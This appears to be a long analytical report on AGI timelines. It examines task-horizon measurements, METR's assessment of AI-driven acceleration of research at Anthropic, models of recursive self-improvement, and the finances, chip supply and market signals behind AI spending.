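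But such tests can also make AI look less capable than it is. METR ignores failed human attempts when it sets a task's length, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. A test that models have almost mastered cannot show further gains. Cotra adds that on very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, agents have already done work that would take a person weeks or months, well beyond the horizon METR measured at the time.

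OpenAI's and Google's internal figures are also biased in both directions. A broken tool or a vague request counts as a failure by the agent, which understates its ability. But staff presumably don't give it work they know will go wrong, which overstates its ability. Naam can correct for some of the first bias, but nobody outside the companies can correct for the second. A low internal figure therefore can't be treated as the true horizon any more than METR's high one can.

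### A measurement that would settle it

An outside evaluator could answer most of these questions with a fixed sample of real work. The evaluator would draw tasks at random from everything an AI company's staff did in a given month, including work they would never think of giving to an agent. A second sample would come from desk jobs far from software, such as handling insurance claims or scheduling hospital operations. People who know the context would do the same tasks, to measure accurately how long humans take and how often they fail. The people who normally use the work would judge it without knowing who or what had produced it. Every few months the evaluator would run new and old models on the same tasks, so that a change in the mix of tasks couldn't be mistaken for a change in ability.

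The software sample would help distinguish between the two readings of OpenAI's data within a year. If METR's pace carries over to real work, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 should pass one hour in about June 2027. At the slower pace in the rough calculation above, it would be little more than 20 minutes by then.

The second sample bears more directly on AGI. If the horizon for insurance claims also doubled every four months, forecasters could extrapolate general ability as they now extrapolate software ability. If it hardly moved, AGI could still arrive by 2028, but only if automated research produced abilities that today's trends don't show.

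## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up development of the next model, and that model helps even more, progress could keep accelerating while people contribute less and less. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The forecasts for 2027 assume that it has begun.

### The feedback loop

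Economists often describe research with an equation in which progress depends on how much effort goes in and how hard new ideas have become to find. For AI software it can take this form:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ ÷ S^β

S is the quality of the software, or how much a company can get out of a given number of chips. E is research effort and c is a constant. λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time repeat some of each other's work. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

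While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as the company hires staff and buys chips. If AI did all the research, software that was twice as good could do twice as much of it on the same chips. E would then grow in step with S, and the outcome would depend on whether the return to research effort, λ ÷ β, is greater than 1.

Suppose that λ is 1, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that the first doubling of S takes six months.

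| Return (λ ÷ β) | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 15 months |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 7½ years |

With a return of 0.5, the second doubling takes four times as much work as the first. The AI doing that work is only twice as productive as before, so the second doubling takes twice as long. Each later doubling also takes twice as long as the one before, and the fifth would take another eight years. With a return of 2, the second doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, so an AI that is twice as productive finishes it in less time than the first.

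No company has reached this table's starting point, because people still do much of the research at all of them. Progress today also depends on hiring and new chips, so it can stay steady even if the return is below 1.

### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress equally

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they would still have had to wait for enough uranium and plutonium. Similarly, AI researchers have to wait for chips, first to test their ideas and then to train the model.

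Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much difference this makes. In her simple model, a company's progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers and computing power for experiments, and she gives these two equal weight, which puts a square root into the sum. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as fast, and half of the company's progress normally comes from better methods:

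better methods arrive √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast

overall progress is (½ × 1.4) + (½ × 1) = 1.2 times as fast

To double overall progress without buying chips any faster, the company would need better methods to arrive three times as fast. Its researchers would have to work 3² = 9 times as fast to achieve this. The size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain, so Cotra assumes better methods arrive two to three times as fast, which means researchers work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten for a company that has been moving faster for several months, because it has used up the easy ideas sooner, so each new one takes more work.

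A tenfold speed-up in this sense means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

The answer depends heavily on giving researchers and experiments equal weight. If researchers accounted for two-thirds of the work of finding methods and experiments for one-third, a fivefold speed-up would triple the rate of new methods. With the weights reversed, tripling the rate would take a 27-fold speed-up.

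### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Four METR researchers spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code staff produced and spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

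The main result is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

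The result relies on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He says someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of the internal models between July and October. Infobae reports that the internal models are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

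METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training models. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, which gives:

increase over the old pace: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

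AI's part of the increase: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

speed-up from AI alone: 1 + 0.72 ≈ 1.7

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of 10 November use this figure of 1.7. It matches the Haiku 5.5 figure by coincidence, since that was an estimate of the whole acceleration rather than AI's share of it. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.5. With METR's figure of 80%, it would be 1.2 if the total speed-up were 1.3, and 2.6 if the total were 3.

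METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But some of the company's growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

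Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon. An index of research automation that Anthropic published in September is consistent with this. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

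Even if Claude had done that 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, the research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level, and Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, extrapolates it to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

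### What Anthropic had told the public

In August Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

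The difference matters because a factor of two is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The July 2026 version measures acceleration against the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

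Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate of 1.9 is too close to two, and too uncertain, to show whether it has. The estimate also uses a different baseline from the policy, which refers to the company's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was higher than the company's average from March 2024 to October 2025, the increase by the policy's measure would be smaller.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that the risks that worry METR would grow if other companies learned how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stood relative to the threshold. Marketplace's *What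 happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) links to a TechCrunch article, published by 24 November, with the headline that Anthropic "warns that it's very close to RSI capability" (recursive self-improvement). The headline gives no figures that outsiders could compare with METR's.

KSL reports that METR relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this as far from the independence of bank examiners. However, Zvi Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR's finding merely reflects what it expected to find.

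### How much AI helps a researcher

If AI is responsible for most of a doubling, Cotra's calculation implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers several times as fast. Available estimates of the speedup range from far below that to above it.

| Evidence | Compared with | Speed-up of a person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Working without AI | 12x |
| Earlier reports from Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | Working without AI | About 6x |
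| Code merged at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 2021–2024 | More than 2x |
| A survey of OpenAI's researchers | Working with GPT-5.2 | About 1.3x |

The 12x figure is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR treats it as very weak evidence. Employees answered by adding an emoji to a Slack message and probably gave it little thought. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey at the company for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. It also noted that people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up accurately.

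Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, says in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that he wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours and would probably have needed a full working week without AI. He might have reported this fivefold speed-up if someone had asked him about his productivity, but it applied to one burst of work. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive.

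The third row is based on the amount of code engineers merge. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR found that if each line were as good and as concise as before, researchers would be more than twice as productive in every economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). But AI may well write longer or worse code than people do, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

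OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep its best AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. They did not have to estimate a multiple themselves. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He converts each answer into a speed-up of about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

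He then applies the same conversion to a sevenfold speed-up, roughly the size needed to explain most of METR's result. A speed-up that large would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best AI models. (The staff figures fit a rule that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so one person working seven times as fast is worth 49 people.) Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade. This is a good reason to distrust the polls, though people may also be bad at imagining a laboratory with a fiftieth of its staff.

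The rows of the table use different baselines, which explains some of the spread. The OpenAI survey's baseline is GPT-5.2, which already helped its users, so the survey leaves out part of AI's total effect. The comparison is still fair for explaining why progress has been faster since late 2025, because the earlier pace already includes any help AI gave before then. The companies could also differ, since Anthropic may have better internal models or use them better.

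### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very probably increased its experiment compute faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

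That would explain roughly a quarter to a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, which would be enough to make 80% look too high. For computing power to matter as much as AI, as Tadepalli expects, it would need to have grown to well over double its trend, or the total acceleration would have to be smaller than METR thinks.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could count the chips' effect as indirectly due to AI. For a forecast, though, it is better to count gains from chips and gains from software separately, because better software can improve itself again next month at little extra cost, whereas more chips take money and factories. AI agents also need chips, which the company could otherwise use for training or rent out. If each further speed-up requires spending much more on agents, AI can accelerate its own development only as fast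 as the company's budget grows.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, and some of its acceleration could come from adopting methods they already used. If the rest of the industry had been improving 1.25 times as fast as Anthropic before October 2025, Anthropic's acceleration measured against that pace would be 1.9 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1.5. Reasoning models are a less likely explanation, because Epoch AI found that they had already sped up progress across the industry in 2024, well inside METR's comparison period.

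Google's recent models give Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He had thought Google DeepMind was out of the race because OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead with better internal models, but DeepMind's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon score very well on benchmarks. DeepMind's own results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If a company can catch up without a large speed-up from AI, then that speed-up doesn't yet decide who leads. But Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind, and METR measured the acceleration partly on Anthropic's unreleased models.

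His last objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but AGI in the AI Futures Project's sense also requires top-level ability in almost every other kind of mental work. Many people with later forecasts think AI will be slow to reach that level in other fields because developers have to collect data in each one. METR's study contains no evidence on this, so while it gives them a reason to expect an automated researcher (SAR) sooner, it gives them little reason to think AGI will follow quickly.

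### Whether the effect will compound

Tom Davidson, whose model the AI Futures Project used as one of its checks, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's result. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, and he finds the evidence for this strong. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, and he finds the evidence for this moderate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into steps:

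higher ECI → more research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

Davidson now thinks a higher ECI adds much more labour than he previously believed, because a moderate rise in the index at Anthropic greatly increased what AI could contribute. A shortage of chips would show in the next step, from more labour to faster progress. Some economists hold that extra labour achieves little without more chips, but Davidson thinks a doubling of progress from labour alone rules out the strong form of that view. A shortage could still slow progress later, as labour becomes more plentiful and chips don't. Some new methods may also work only on larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without more training compute.

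He changed his mind least about how much progress a given amount of effort brings. But he points out that anyone who denies that AI supplied the extra labour has to explain the faster progress some other way, which may mean concluding that each unit of effort now achieves more. Either explanation would make acceleration more likely.

Tadepalli's point about experiments offers one way to resolve this dilemma. If Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, total effort rose because the company spent more, and neither step need be stronger than Davidson used to think. Such an increase would also weaken his case against the economists, since he assumes that only labour has accelerated. Both arguments depend on how much this computing power grew, which METR has not published.

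METR looked for obstacles and saw no sign that methods, data or computing power for training or experiments would significantly hold back progress over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as more information arrived, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects it to become two to three times as fast once AI research is fully automated.

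### How to find out

Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing its monthly computing power for experiments relative to the trend before October 2025. If it stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation would fail, but if it tripled relative to the trend, METR's 80% figure would be hard to defend. Anthropic would probably consider this data confidential, but it could let METR publish the ratio without the amounts. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could give legislators the evidence without giving it to competitors.

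Anthropic could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question about what they would give up. A better test would be to pick some research teams at random to use a model from late 2025 for two months while the others kept the newest one. Outside judges who didn't know which teams had which model would then compare what the teams achieved. The company would lose little research progress if AI makes researchers only 1.3 times as fast. If AI makes them seven times as fast, the loss would be very large, but the difference would be obvious within days and the company could stop early.

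The experiment would measure how much AI helps individual teams, so outsiders would still have to watch the company's overall pace. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, growth in its AECI should fall back towards the industry's during 2027. If the loop is compounding, growth should rise well above 1.9 times the old rate. If growth stayed at 1.9 times the old rate while hiring and computing power stayed on trend, then by Cotra's reasoning AI's contribution would still be increasing, because ideas get harder to find and AI would have to help more every month to maintain that pace.

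## The commercial incentives and whether the spending can last

AI companies have to order chips and data centres years before they know how much these will earn. Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s depend on customers and investors continuing to fund this spending, and even a forecast of AGI in 2027 depends on another year of funding.

### What companies and investors hope to gain

The largest commercial incentive is a share of what the world pays for knowledge work. Anthropic valued the knowledge work done worldwide in 2025 at $40 trillion, about a third of the world economy, in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Software companies usually estimate their market from what customers spend on software. But a product that does a whole job competes for the wages of the people who do it now, as the venture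 investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*.

But the $40 trillion is what employers pay people, and they would pay much less for AI to do the same work. If AI did legal research for a tenth of a lawyer's fee, spending on legal research would fall by nine-tenths unless clients bought far more of it. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called an earlier figure of $30 trillion absurd because the whole US economy produces only about $32.5 trillion a year.

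Companies also hope that an early lead will compound. A better model brings in customers, whose money buys chips for the next model, and the model can also help with the research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that without such self-improvement it will lose to its rivals.

The commercial half of that loop looks weak so far. Anthropic's customers spend more every month, but many have no long-term contract. The company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when, in thezvi's view, competitors had better models. If customers leave that easily, a company can keep its lead only if the lead speeds up its research.

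Companies also spend to protect themselves against rivals, a motive that matters most to those that are already rich. Suppose an established firm is worth $3 trillion and would lose a third of that if someone else built AGI first. If heavy spending cut the chance of that loss from 20% to 10%, the spending would be worth $100 billion to the firm before counting any new sales. Google and Microsoft build their own AI products and have also bought shares in Anthropic.

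### Why a small chance can justify heavy spending

This hypothetical calculation is for a company deciding whether to spend $200 billion trying to build AGI. It starts from Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion, and every other number is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work AI takes over | Half | $20 trillion a year |
| Price of AI compared with wages | One-fifth | $4 trillion a year |
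| The company's share of sales | One-quarter | $1 trillion a year |
| Profit | 30% of sales | $300 billion a year |
| Value of the business once it exists | 15 years of profit | $4.5 trillion |
| Value today | Five years away, discounted at 10% a year | $2.8 trillion |
| Chance that all this happens | 10% | $280 billion |

The attempt is worth $80 billion more than it costs, even though it fails nine times out of ten. An investor with many other holdings can accept those odds.

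The steps are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the answer. The profit margin is the weakest step because it could plausibly be wrong by the most. If several companies reach AGI at about the same time, or cheap open models follow a few months behind, competition could push the margin from 30% down to 3%. The attempt would then be worth $28 billion, even if AGI arrived on schedule and changed the world. Brunicki raises a similar concern about Anthropic, whose customers may switch to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems.

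The result also depends on when AGI arrives. If it is 20 years away instead of five, discounting cuts the result to about $67 billion, and the company shouldn't make the attempt.

### Revenue, spending and valuations in November 2026

US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI, which is still private, has published no accounts. Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's 2025 figures come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

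| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Unaudited |
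| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, October 2026, as a yearly rate | $50 billion | Unknown | One anonymous source |

The Anthropic figures come from two Financial Express reports on its filings, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Newspapers also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $94 billion was an accounting charge rather than a loss of money. Anthropic had raised funds with notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost.

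Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a sharp slowdown from the second, when it more than doubled. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6 times in a year. The company also went from an operating profit back to a loss, mainly because it hired $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

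On 19 November Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to list its shares. Buyers paid $83 a share, or $81.3 billion in all, the most any company has raised in a stock-market debut. About $79 billion of that went to Anthropic, and the rest went to its founders for a few of their own shares. Chip and cloud companies invested another $26 billion privately. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

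News reports valued Anthropic at between $1.3 trillion and over $2 trillion that day. The top figure reflects a brief high in the morning. At the closing price, the company was worth $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those promised to employees and others, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI is seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but that is only an asking price, and there are no public accounts to check it against.

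The largest figures are for future spending. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) lists another $150–175 billion in possible payments whose amounts aren't fixed. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

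Anthropic has to pay $447.5 billion under contracts that run to the end of 2030, and it can afford the early payments. About $70 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, roughly what the company would earn if sales stayed at their third-quarter level. Its cash and short-term investments, together with its share of the money raised in November, come to about $237 billion, a little over half of the contract total. But the payments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027, so revenue has to keep rising.

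Most of these contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the chips. The main exception is a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many customers can leave whenever they like. A drop in sales would therefore hurt Anthropic quickly, because most of its bills would stay the same.

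### Chips, electricity and data

The most thorough study of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The study concluded that this growth could probably continue to the end of the decade, allowing a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

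Electricity was the tightest limit. A single site might get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a large nuclear reactor supplies about one. Developers could get more by spreading a training run over several sites, provided they connected them with very fast links. Chips came next, mainly because few factories can package the most advanced ones or make the memory they need. (Export controls affect who gets the chips more than how many there are.)

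Data looked less restrictive but harder to estimate. Other work at Epoch AI in 2024 suggested that developers would use up public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They can also train on images, video, and problems that a computer can generate and check, though these problems work best in mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI's later work has mostly raised the expected demand without finding a limit that would stop growth. In 2025 it estimated with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also from 2025, again found that growth could continue, with computing clusters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. Both studies predate the midterm elections of November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)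 suggests that AI contributed to large gains in those elections by Democratic candidates sceptical of data centres. A local refusal can delay a data centre for years even where there is enough power.

### Whether finance can keep up

Money may run short before electricity does. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing power, or $39 billion as a yearly rate. Suppose its computing power grew fourfold a year, as training runs have. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says the price of a given amount of computing has usually fallen by about 30% a year. Spending would then rise 2.8-fold a year:

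2026: $39 billion

2028: $39 billion × 2.8² ≈ $310 billion

2030: $39 billion × 2.8⁴ ≈ $2.4 trillion

The last figure would mean one company spending the equivalent of about 2% of today's world economy on computing in one year, far more than Anthropic has contracted for. If computing still took 58% of revenue, the company would need sales of about $4.2 trillion, a tenth of what employers now pay for knowledge work.

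Revenue has grown faster than that so far. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth can't last long unless AI takes over a large part of the world's desk work. So by about 2030, either AI will be doing that work or growth in computing power will have slowed sharply.

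Rising prices could make the squeeze worse. In early 2026 the cost of renting chips rose by 30% in four months instead of falling. Todd thinks it could go much higher if AI learns to do a remote worker's whole job, because a chip that rents for about $2 an hour can already run about ten copies of a GPT-5-level system, while even one office worker costs about $50 an hour. Companies sign ten-year contracts partly because they expect computing power to be worth more later.

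Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as orders. The chip and cloud companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic include AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic buys computing power from several of them. An investor that gets much of its money back this way has less reason to question whether the orders make sense. A fall in AI spending would also reduce these investors' own sales, so they could all become cautious at the same time.

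New share issues are also an unreliable source of finance. Truist, an investment firm, studied 32 of the biggest listings in history and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

### Are recent gains too expensive to run?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that recent progress is as cheap as earlier progress. A company pays once to train a larger model and can then spread the cost over all its customers. But reasoning models do better partly because they reason for longer, which costs money every time they are used. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared models at different lengths of reasoning and attributed most of the improvement to the extra length.

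He also doubts that more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, can replace the extra thinking. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much thinking per answer. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take roughly 10,000 times as much training. Developers could afford the first few increases because they had started with very little training of this kind, but each further increase is expensive.

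Epoch AI responds that the cost of any given ability doesn't stay high. Its researchers found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of matching a fixed score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs $900 today would cost $100 next year and about $11 the year after.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the newest abilities can always be expensive while last year's become cheap. How much that expense matters depends on the definition of AGI. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, and the Forecasting Research Institute allows at most five times their cost, so high running costs could delay AGI under either definition. The definition of an automated AI researcher (SAR) has no such limit, and a company might pay ten times a researcher's salary for one if it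 expected to get its next model sooner.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that running costs haven't yet outgrown what customers will pay. Its computing bill fell from about 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. That share rose slightly in the third quarter, so the problem Ord describes may only have been postponed.

### What a spending slump would do to timelines

In Cotra's simple model, an AI company would progress at half its normal rate if its computing power for training stopped growing. Suppose a milestone is three years away at the normal rate, and investors stop funding that growth after one year. The remaining two years of progress would then take four, and the milestone would arrive two years late. The real delay would probably be longer, because a shortage of chips would slow experiments too.

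The data centres would remain after a slump, and if their owners went bankrupt, someone else could run them cheaply. Researchers would also have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

Forecasters with the shortest timelines rely least on continued investment. Money for 2027 is largely in place, and if automated research works as they expect, software could keep improving on the chips companies already have. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 has to assume that investors will keep funding its development for six more years, or that funding will recover after a crash. For this reason, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year could well fall in the 2030s.

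### What interest rates imply

If AGI were near, financial markets might be expected to show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that the best place to look is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula puts it like this:

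r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer, and m is the yearly chance of death. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1, growth of 2% and no added risk, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Long-term real interest rates were below 2% in early 2023. The three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within about 30 years. A trader who disagreed could bet on rising rates and would make money as soon as other traders changed their minds.

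The argument works better against certainty than against a serious possibility. A saver might see a 10% chance that a 30-year bond's final payment will be worthless to her because she will be either extremely rich or dead by then. She would pay about 10% less for the bond, but spread over 30 years, this raises the interest rate by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing can easily hide the first increase but would be unlikely to hide the second.

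Critics also argue that few bond traders have thought much about AGI, and that those who have may not want to wait years for the rest of the market to agree with them. A trader who expects the world to end would gain nothing from a bet that pays out too late to spend the money. The formula uses average consumption, but people who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Low rates would also be compatible with AGI in 2028 if AGI took years to produce 30% growth, or never produced it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

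In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, that means investors came to think a boom or a catastrophe less likely. It could also mean that bond prices respond to AI in ways the economic model leaves out.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's value of $1.8 trillion would make sense if investors saw about a 64% chance of the outcome in the worked example and thought the company worthless otherwise. It would also make sense without AGI. Nolan reports that the company aims for nearly $200 billion of annual sales by the end of the decade. At a 30% margin, that is about $60 billion of profit, and investors sometimes pay 30 times profit for a company that is still growing, which would value it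 at about $1.8 trillion. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) points out that shareholders have no reason to price in a catastrophe, because they couldn't spend the money if it came.

### Why company leaders have a reason to forecast early dates

In the worked example, the company's attempt is worth about four times as much if AGI is five years away rather than 20. A chief executive who persuades investors of the earlier date can raise far more money without changing anything else about the business. Early dates also help to recruit staff, who take part of their pay in shares, and to persuade customers not to wait.

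Brunicki expects professional investors to build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products, and to treat the claim of a $30 trillion market as something like a mission statement. He thinks small investors are more likely to take it literally.

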